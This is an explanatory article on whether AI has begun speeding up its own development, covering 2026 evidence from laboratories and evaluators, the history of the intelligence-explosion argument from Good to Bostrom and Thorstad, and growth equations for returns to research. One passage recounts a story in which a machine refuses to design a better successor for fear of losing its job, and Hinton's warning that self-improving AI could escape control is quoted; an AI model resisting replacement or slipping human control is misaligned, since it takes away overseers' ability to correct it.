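# Has an intelligence explosion begun? How to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development

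## What "it has begun" can mean

An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI at an ever faster rate. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, and it remained a thought experiment for decades. In 2026 it became a factual dispute. That November METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, though "with substantial uncertainty", as *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) noted. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at the rival company OpenAI, described in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, how some prominent people in AI safety wrote that the finding made them feel physically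 ill. Sceptics answered that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing even faster.

People mostly debate this question under another name, recursive self-improvement (RSI), which means using AI to build better AI that in turn builds better AI. They differ on how autonomous the AI must be before the term applies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies count any feedback from AI on the improvement of a model, while others mean AI that pursues that improvement with full autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree on whether RSI has begun there.

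### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the process of setting those numbers.

The work starts when a researcher suspects that a change to the network's structure, its data or its training procedure would give a better model. A full training run costs too much to use for testing a hunch, so the team first tries the change on small models, checks whether the gain holds as the models grow, and drops most of what it tries. Other teams gather and filter data, and have existing models write some of it (synthetic data). The network is then pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as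 programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Evaluators then test how capable and how dangerous the model is, and their findings suggest ideas for the next round. In practice, the stages overlap.

AI now has a part in most of these stages. Ball lists software engineering, experiment design, synthetic data generation, and analysis. Companies most often quote the share of code that AI writes, because it is the easiest to count. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. By October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling that number "meaningless" because AI influenced every piece of code the company touched, according to the Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

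So far, people still choose what research to pursue. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research institute RAND, describes RSI as AI systems contributing to their own improvement. They found that several frontier laboratories report that AI generates most of their code, but that no system known to the public sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of a model's improvement comes from an AI's ideas.

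### Compute, labour and better methods

People in the field say "compute" for computation, and a laboratory spends it in three ways:

- Training compute goes into training a model.
- Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas before they enter a model.
- Inference compute goes into running trained models, including those that help with research.

All three rely largely on the same stock of chips, which a company can't expand whenever it wants. Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's current compute was "a function of decisions I made in 2024", and that everyone in the industry wanted twice as much as they had planned.

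Research labour is the thinking and engineering that go into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Uplift is the ratio of the research labour a person delivers with AI to what they deliver without it. With an uplift of 3, one researcher using AI does the work of three without it. An AI worker is a running copy of a model, so a company can turn inference compute into research labour by running more copies. This is why Ball could predict that the effective workforce of each big American laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*.

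Successful research labour produces algorithmic progress, which means better methods that give the same capability for less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress.

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. A year later it trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁶, and in the meantime its researchers have found methods that reach any given capability with half the computation. Each operation now does the work of two old ones. Effective compute has grown 3 × 2 = 6 times. Counted in doublings, about three fifths of that growth came from hardware and two fifths from better methods. Had the company bought no extra computation and found methods six times as efficient, effective compute would have grown just as much, and the successor would in principle score the same on every test. The scores alone do not tell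 an observer which of the two happened. (The multiplication is itself a simplification, since some methods save more at large scale than at small.)

AI that helps with research mainly affects the algorithmic factor. Even there, more labour is not enough, because testing new methods uses experiment compute. A laboratory with a hundred times more ideas but the same number of chips would have to delay testing most of them.

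Finally, acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. At an acceleration of 2, capabilities advance as much in six months as they did in a year during the earlier period. The figure means little without its baseline, because a slow earlier period makes the current rate look fast.

### Five claims

With these terms, "it has begun" breaks up into at least five claims:

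1. Researchers use AI in AI research.
2. AI capabilities are improving faster than before.
3. AI's help with research is the main cause of that speed-up.
4. The speed-up feeds itself, so that progress goes on accelerating without ever faster growth in people or hardware.
5. AI builds its successor without humans.

Only the self-feeding speed-up should be called an intelligence explosion. Each claim on the list is bolder than the one before, but none implies the next, because in some real or easily imagined cases one holds and the next fails.

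Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a real example in October 2026 in its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) (roughly, "Google announces self-improving AI; the company's own report sees no acceleration") gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and about 88% still needed human editing. Yet DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research. Its internal index of Gemini's progress, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, about 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepMind based its judgement partly on a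 survey of just 12 senior staff, so the report is weak evidence that there was no speed-up. It does show that DeepMind used AI heavily without a speed-up large enough to detect.

This can happen for ordinary reasons. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project still needs the other 60%. It finishes about 1.7 times as fast, and no further gain in coding will shorten it. Good ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a laboratory could need more and more AI help just to keep its old pace.

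A speed-up may have causes other than AI. Argon scored above DeepMind's trend line, and the company credited greater investment and computing capacity. More staff or a single lucky discovery by a human researcher could have the same effect. The sceptics who pointed to Anthropic's spending were making this kind of objection, and they could do so while accepting that its models were improving faster.

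If AI is the main cause and has doubled the pace of progress, but next year's better models add nothing to the pace beyond what this year's already do, progress stays at double speed. That would be a large change for everyone who lives with the technology, but it would not be runaway progress. For the speed-up to feed itself, the better models must speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. The condition about people and hardware is needed because a company can also accelerate progress by buying more chips. If it runs twice as many AI researchers each year only because it has twice as many chips each year, the acceleration will last only as long as it can afford to keep doubling its chips.

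A self-feeding loop could still include people. A small group might choose the research directions while AI systems did everything else, with each generation of systems making more progress per human decision than the last. This would work until the people became the bottleneck, which might happen early or late.

Evidence that AI can develop itself autonomously wouldn't show that its development is speeding up either, so at this point the items on the list stop being successive steps. An AI might build its successor with no human help and yet take longer over each generation, because each is harder to improve than the one before. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam grants that AI already helps to improve itself and asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would become a runaway process.

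### Weak and strong recursion

Ball's November 2026 newsletter divides recursion more simply, into weak and strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for further railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball regards this as the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, that has never happened. Even humans do not qualify, because although each generation inherits the knowledge of the last, nobody designs better brains for their children.

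Strong recursion is the claim that AI builds its successor without humans. Weak recursion requires only that AI contributes substantially to AI research, but AI can also be the main cause of a speed-up under weak recursion. The self-feeding speed-up does not clearly belong to either category. Ball likens weak recursion to compounding growth and expects that it could bring faster gains than any so far, within the limits of the capital that the builders can raise. His distinction depends on who does the planning, so a reader who learns that a laboratory shows "only" weak recursion still knows little about how fast it is progressing.

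Ball reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of the strong kind. METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers and managers did the specifying. This part of his argument is doubtful, because the phrase describes the tasks on which the models got better, not how Anthropic divides up its research. An AI that ran a laboratory alone could produce the same result. The observation by Sarma and colleagues that no disclosed system sets its own agenda supports his conclusion better. Ball is right to point out that although METR ruled out training compute as the source of the speed-up, AI research assistants run on inference compute, which every frontier laboratory has expanded enormously.

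In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions divided the range between the two kinds of recursion into five stages, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports. At the lowest stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself, and later it works out what new information or experience it needs. At the highest stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers also insist that an improvement must last beyond the current task and pass to successor systems, which rules out a chatbot that only corrects its own answer.

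### What speakers mean by "RSI"

Public statements from the autumn of 2026 show that "recursive self-improvement" can mean more than one thing. On 16 September Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies the present boom, told reporters after a closed briefing at the US Capitol that "AI is designing better AI". "That's called recursive self-improvement," he added, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), and he warned that it would get out of control unless somebody acted. Taken literally, his statement means that AI itself does the designing, which goes beyond anything that Sarma and colleagues could find in public. If Hinton meant that AI takes part in the design, he was right, but then his warning about losing control needs a further argument. In a paper they signed the same month, he and other scientists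 made the more careful claim that automating AI research *could* trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin used the term for something milder. He said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to the Hindustan Times, and explained that its researchers now build each new version "hand in hand" with the current one. Since researchers are still involved, this is only the use of AI in AI research. His remark is consistent with DeepMind's finding, from about the same time, that its research had not measurably sped up.

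Pichai covered both senses in one interview later that month. He said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI," but also that "you have RSI loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development. A headline could accurately quote either statement on its own. The end state is AI that improves itself with no human in the loop, while the loops are what Brin was talking about.

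This confusion matters most in forecasts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. According to the Hindustan Times, most of the researchers interviewed by the firm Gladstone AI, including staff of Anthropic and DeepMind, expected in October that RSI would emerge within three to twelve months. By Thickstun's definition, it already had. The forecast is informative only if the researchers meant something much closer to autonomy, and anyone who wants to check it in 2027 will need to know how much closer.

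## The argument from I. J. Good to the present

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of early ideas about AI. Turing described how machines might learn and improve. By 1959 Good had added the idea that once people had a machine that was "good enough", they could use it to design a better one. Later writers quote his 1965 version.

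### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then takes a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
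3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore surpasses people at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine could do the same, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4 has a gap, because a machine could beat every human designer and still be unable to improve on its own design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap by noting that a machine designed by people is one of the machines people can design. If a better designer can always produce something better than a worse designer's best work, then the machine can improve on anything people can design, including itself.

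Step 5 repeats this at every generation, so each more intelligent machine must also be a better designer, and the gains must not shrink towards nothing as the design problem gets harder. Good did not argue for either assumption. He came closest with a guess about cost, in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". That would be a very large gain in intelligence for a doubling of cost, and he offered no calculation to support it.

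Good did not say how fast the process would go either. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but that is only when the process would start. All five steps of his argument would still hold if each machine took thirty years to design its successor, so the argument does not establish the great speed that "explosion" suggests.

### Adding a rate and a date

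Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, added a rate to the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He began with the cost of computing, which was halving about every four years, and assumed that the decline was the work of the world's computer scientists. If machines as good as those scientists doubled the size of the community, the cost would halve every two years instead. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

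He put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, with c = 1 for the people alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, the community grows with the money spent and with what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A at 0.1733, so that people working alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because the growth rate of c depends on c², c eventually grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date.

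The timing of the infinity depends only weakly on spending. At R = 1, a year's spending would buy enough hardware, at the starting price, to match the whole human community, and the infinity comes after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that money it comes after 21.5 years, less than five times as long. Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for ten thousand artificial scientists would cost $100 million in 2025, forty years after he wrote, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. That gives R = 0.1 and an infinity about 11 years later, around 2036.

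He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. His date also depended on machines with roughly human ability in science. He thought they needed a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years to develop. Early attempts at self-improvement had not gone well. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for its own use.

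Solomonoff kept A constant in his equations. This is a strong assumption about returns, because it means each researcher keeps producing the same percentage improvement no matter how far computing has advanced.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous under the name "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected progress on ever shorter time scales after that. He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines would test them faster still. The analogy explains why progress might be fast, but it gives no way to calculate the speed.

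Two other points in the essay are more useful for judging the matter today. Vinge distinguished thinking faster from thinking better, noting that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He also wrote that if no runaway were coming, people would see hardware improvement level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

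Chalmers later made the same distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In a pure speed explosion, the designers run on the computers that they improve. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. The designers need not become more intelligent. Machines could also become more intelligent with each generation without the generations getting shorter.

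### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers also rewrote Good's argument as three claims, so that critics could see which one they would have to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

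Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. Good had already met a comic example in a science fiction story, where a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. (Good's answer was that it could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment.)

Chalmers supported the claim that AI will arrive partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The move from AI to AI+ depends on whether people can improve the method that produced the AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but nobody can adjust it to produce more intelligent ones. With machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

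The move from AI+ to AI++ follows the loop Good described. Chalmers assumed that each system builds a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount, so enough generations reach AI++. This assumption rests on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Good's steps can all be true without an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the series passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th generation. Chalmers himself considered the case in which the gain is 10% at first, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

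Chalmers named this thesis as the most promising place to attack. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because greater intelligence does not bring greater design ability. Two years later, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2012) answered a symposium of 26 contributions on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

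### Returns and resistance

In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made returns on investment the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In his account, a system uses thinking to improve its own hardware or algorithms, the improvement lets it think more, and it reinvests the extra thinking in further improvement. The outcome depends on how much more thinking each round produces. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the growth of the human brain during evolution, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. He did not claim to have settled what the returns are, and proposed that each side write down its curve of expected returns so that researchers could use historical evidence to rule some out.

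Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known formula: the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of such effort needed for one more unit of improvement. A feedback loop forms when the system supplies part of the effort itself, because optimization power then grows with the system's intelligence. The pace of improvement from then on also depends on recalcitrance.

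In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. These figures can be reproduced by assuming that outside designers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, and that the system begins by contributing as much effort as all its outside designers. If recalcitrance is constant instead and the other assumptions stay the same, the system is three times as intelligent after 18 months as at the start, and its intelligence keeps growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

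Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI were a simulated human brain, engineers could simplify it and run it faster. A system trained on little text could improve by reading a whole library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible, but he objects that they are the easy gains that follow any new technology, and that Bostrom needs them to continue through many rounds. Bostrom conceded that improvements to brain simulations might soon meet diminishing returns. The formula is a good way to organise the dispute, but settling it requires measuring recalcitrance.

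### Objections to the logic

Some critics think the argument would fail whatever the data. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is situated, meaning that a mind solves problems with the help of a body, tools, other people and a culture. He held that most of what people call human intelligence is stored in their civilisation. In his view, nobody has general intelligence in the abstract, so no machine can increase it by redesigning its own brain. He added that a very high IQ rarely makes a person a great scientist, because circumstances limit what the brain can do.

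This is a serious problem for Good's wording, which treats intelligence as one quantity. But Chalmers had already shown that the loop needs only some capacity that helps create systems with more of that capacity. His example was programming ability. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability can explode, and any other ability that depends on it will increase too. Brains also matter, not only circumstances, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a human household does not become an engineer. Chollet is still right that a system's surroundings may hold it back. An AI in a laboratory has chips, code and the published literature around it, but the question is whether it has enough of them.

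Thorstad disputes the link between intelligence and design ability. Chalmers had supported proportionality with the example of Turing: the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work, so intelligence and design ability are different things. He adds that the example comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that one example is weak evidence for a general relationship. Both criticisms are sound. They defeat Chalmers's evidence but leave his thesis open, and they are a reason to measure ability at AI research directly instead of inferring it from general intelligence.

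Thorstad also argues from the burden of proof that extraordinary evidence is needed for a claim as extraordinary as sustained growth until machines exceed people as people exceed mice. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published article he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. Lack of support is a reason to start with a low probability, which new evidence can raise. The burden also depends on the size of the claim. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. A claim that progress will accelerate for several years needs far less support than a claim that a machine will gain godlike powers, but such progress would still be runaway growth while it lasted.

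### Objections that predict a number

The most damaging objection to Solomonoff's constant A comes from measurements of something very like it. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the old percentage rate only because the industry put far more people and money into the work. Other fields show the same pattern. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Good ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad stresses that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

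The reply is that diminishing returns slow a loop but don't necessarily stop it. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the problem gets harder. The supply of human researchers depends on births, schools and budgets, but in the loop each improvement adds to the supply. The chip figures allow a rough check. At one doubling every two years, performance doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research productivity halved about four times, or once every five doublings. If A declines at that pace in Solomonoff's equations, the runaway is delayed but still happens. However, his equations favor a runaway because they assume that artificial scientists get cheaper in proportion to computing and that nothing else runs short. For AI software the balance could go either way, and economists express it as a single ratio, r, the returns to research effort.

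Chollet made a related claim about science as a whole, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. He judged that science still advances at a roughly linear pace, even though its resources grow exponentially. Thorstad reports a similar result from Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

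These findings depend heavily on the unit. Strength at chess and Go is usually measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers noted that for any scale on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Calling progress "linear" is informative only if the critic says what the units are and why they matter. For Good's loop, the relevant unit is how much faster a better system gets research done. Past science also differs from the loop, because it gained more people and better tools but its researchers' brains stayed the same.

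Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is harder to answer. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve, like Solomonoff's, to world population, whose growth had been accelerating for centuries. The curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The curve described past growth well enough but failed as a forecast because the process behind that growth changed. Anyone who fits such a curve to AI progress needs independent reasons to think the process will stay the same.

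Bottlenecks and physical limits would also end the growth at some point. As with the project in which AI did all the coding, the steps that machines cannot speed up limit the overall pace, and mines, factories and power stations take time to build. Chalmers accepted that physics limits intelligence, but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near that limit. The dispute is therefore about how far an explosion could go before it stopped.

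The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, doubted that the loop could be concentrated in one place. He thought innovation consists mostly of small improvements, made by many firms and spread across the economy through trade and copying. A single machine or team would have to compete with everything the rest of the world discovers, so he did not expect a project in a basement to quickly become a world power. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than all those small improvements, and he pointed to the modest biological changes that separate people from other apes.

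Hanson's objection is about where the growth happens. He has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months, which is an explosion by most standards. On his view, the leading developer will stay close to its rivals and progress through many small gains. He would be wrong if one company used its own AI to pull steadily further ahead. If several companies sped up together, an intelligence explosion could be under way and he could still be right.

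### Starting below human level

Good defined his first machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It is therefore by definition a better designer than people are, and human researchers become unnecessary once it exists. The systems that companies use in 2026 surpass most people at some tasks but do not meet his definition, so someone has to measure their value to AI research task by task, in laboratories where people still make the main decisions.

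The older writers considered this case, mostly in passing. Good expected that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working closely together. He also foresaw a funding feedback loop, in which the achievements of such partnerships "by say 1980" would attract large grants for further development. Vinge called the joint route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle begin with a system well below human level if it could improve itself or design a better successor, but he found it far from obvious that any such system would exist.

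Good's process begins on the day the machine is switched on. When AI assistants improve gradually, their contribution starts near zero and grows, so an observer should not expect to find a single starting date. Solomonoff's equations can describe this gradual start because c includes both people and machines. If AI adds a tenth to a field's research labour, c rises from 1 to 1.1 and the four-year doubling time shortens to about three years and eight months. An observer could easily mistake that change for ordinary variation.

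## How to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself

Solomonoff assumed that researchers' productivity stays constant. Economists who study AI have replaced that assumption with a quantity they can try to measure, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

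Much of this work starts from a deliberately extreme case, in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips never grows. Runaway progress under those conditions is called a software intelligence explosion. Holding the hardware fixed keeps a company's spending out of the calculation. It also makes practical sense to treat software separately, because a laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the paper that Hinton signed.

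### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency, which here means the amount of AI work that the fixed chips can do. Let R be cumulative research effort, counted from the beginning of the field. Setting both to 1 at the start gives:

S = R^r

To double S, the field must multiply R by 2^(1/r). That factor is 2 when r = 1, about 1.41 when r = 2, and 4 when r = 0.5.

With research fully automated, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and research effort accumulates twice as fast:

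dR/dt = k × S

Here k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Now compare one doubling of S with the next. R starts the next one 2^(1/r) times higher and must again grow by the same factor, so the amount of new research needed is 2^(1/r) times as large. At every corresponding point, though, there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives:

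length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes longer.

The older arguments fit into this formula. Solomonoff's constant A corresponds to an infinite r, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The semiconductor figures, in which research productivity halved about once every five doublings, correspond to an r of about 5. Although Bloom and colleagues' figures look very favourable to a runaway, they measure research input in dollars, which buy equipment as well as labour, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases.

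### Three cases

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson chose this figure for language models in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), as a compromise between about eight months for training efficiency and under four months for the cost of running a model.

| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
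|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | about 27 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | about 20 months |

At r = 0.7, AI improves itself indefinitely without human help, but the tenth doubling takes more than seven years. At r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially, which is fast by the standards of most industries, but the growth rate stays constant.

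At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the next three take 4.24, 3 and 2.12 months, and the tenth takes eight days. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency.

For people living through the process, the starting pace matters as much as r. Even with r = 2, if the first doubling took five years, all the doubling times together would add up to about 17 years.

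The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's efforts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accounts for this with an exponent p, which changes the ratio to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Setting p = 1 gives the simple formula. At p = 0.5 and r = 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, and the series converges to about 38 months instead of 20. Duplication slows the acceleration for a given r, but the threshold is still r = 1.

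### Why the process would stop before the limit

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software efficiency doubles, until r reaches zero at a ceiling. They put that ceiling at 10^6 to 10^16 times the software efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and they say this estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

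With their median estimate of r, 1.2, the acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings. If the ceiling is near the middle of their range, the pace of progress less than doubles before then. An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for progress to accelerate, but not dramatically.

Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can currently take three months or more. In the r = 2 case the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months, so by then a laboratory would need either much shorter runs or ways to improve a model without retraining it. Researchers also have to solve some problems in sequence, because each answer determines the next question. Economists have checked such equations against industries that grow by a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well the equations describe growth of several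 hundred percent.

### A one-off speed-up fades

The analysis so far assumes that AI already does all the research. A small calculation shows that progress in a laboratory where people still do some of the research can speed up sharply without a self-sustaining loop.

Imagine that a laboratory has been doubling its research effort every year by hiring, so that its cumulative effort also doubles every year. It then adopts an AI assistant that triples what each researcher gets done, an uplift of 3, but never improves. Research effort jumps to three times its old trend and stays at three times that trend. Progress is three times as fast as before at first, but only 1.5 times as fast after one year, 1.2 times after two years, and 1.09 times after three years.

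The speed-up fades because progress depends on the amount of new research relative to the total of past research, and that total has been growing faster too. The laboratory eventually returns to its old pace but stays about 19 months ahead of where it would have been. This happens at any value of r. The uplift would have to quadruple every year to hold progress at three times the old pace.

Anyone measuring the laboratory's progress in the first year would find a real acceleration caused entirely by AI, but it would not be an explosion.

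Davidson and Houlden separate the initial jump in speed from any later acceleration. They estimate that replacing each human researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Whether progress accelerates further after that jump depends on r.

This affects how to read their best-known forecast, a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year. They assume that software has recently supplied half of all progress, so an eightfold jump sustained for a year would bring four years' worth even without further acceleration. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the jump.

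A speed-up can also end because AI improves only some parts of the work, and the other parts then limit the whole, as they did in the project with automated coding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such an episode a "growth spurt" and estimates that the present loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware can do, AI can at most double its speed.

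### Adding experiment compute

The simple equation counts labour but not experiment compute. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The simplest one in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = L^a × K^(1 − a)

F is effective research effort, L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of labour. Extra labour always increases effective research, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If a = 0.5 and K stays the same, a hundred times more labour gives ten times more effective research, and ten thousand times more gives a hundred times more.

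Under Cobb-Douglas, fixed compute simply lowers r. If a = 0.5, a field with an r of 1.6 when labour and compute grow together has an r of 0.8 when only labour grows, so its progress slows down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden use this function. With their median values, and after allowing for duplicated work, the 900-fold increase in labour from their 30 fast copies gives a speed-up of about 15 times. They chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious.

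Cobb-Douglas assumes one particular degree to which labour can replace compute. The constant-elasticity function makes that degree adjustable:

F = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

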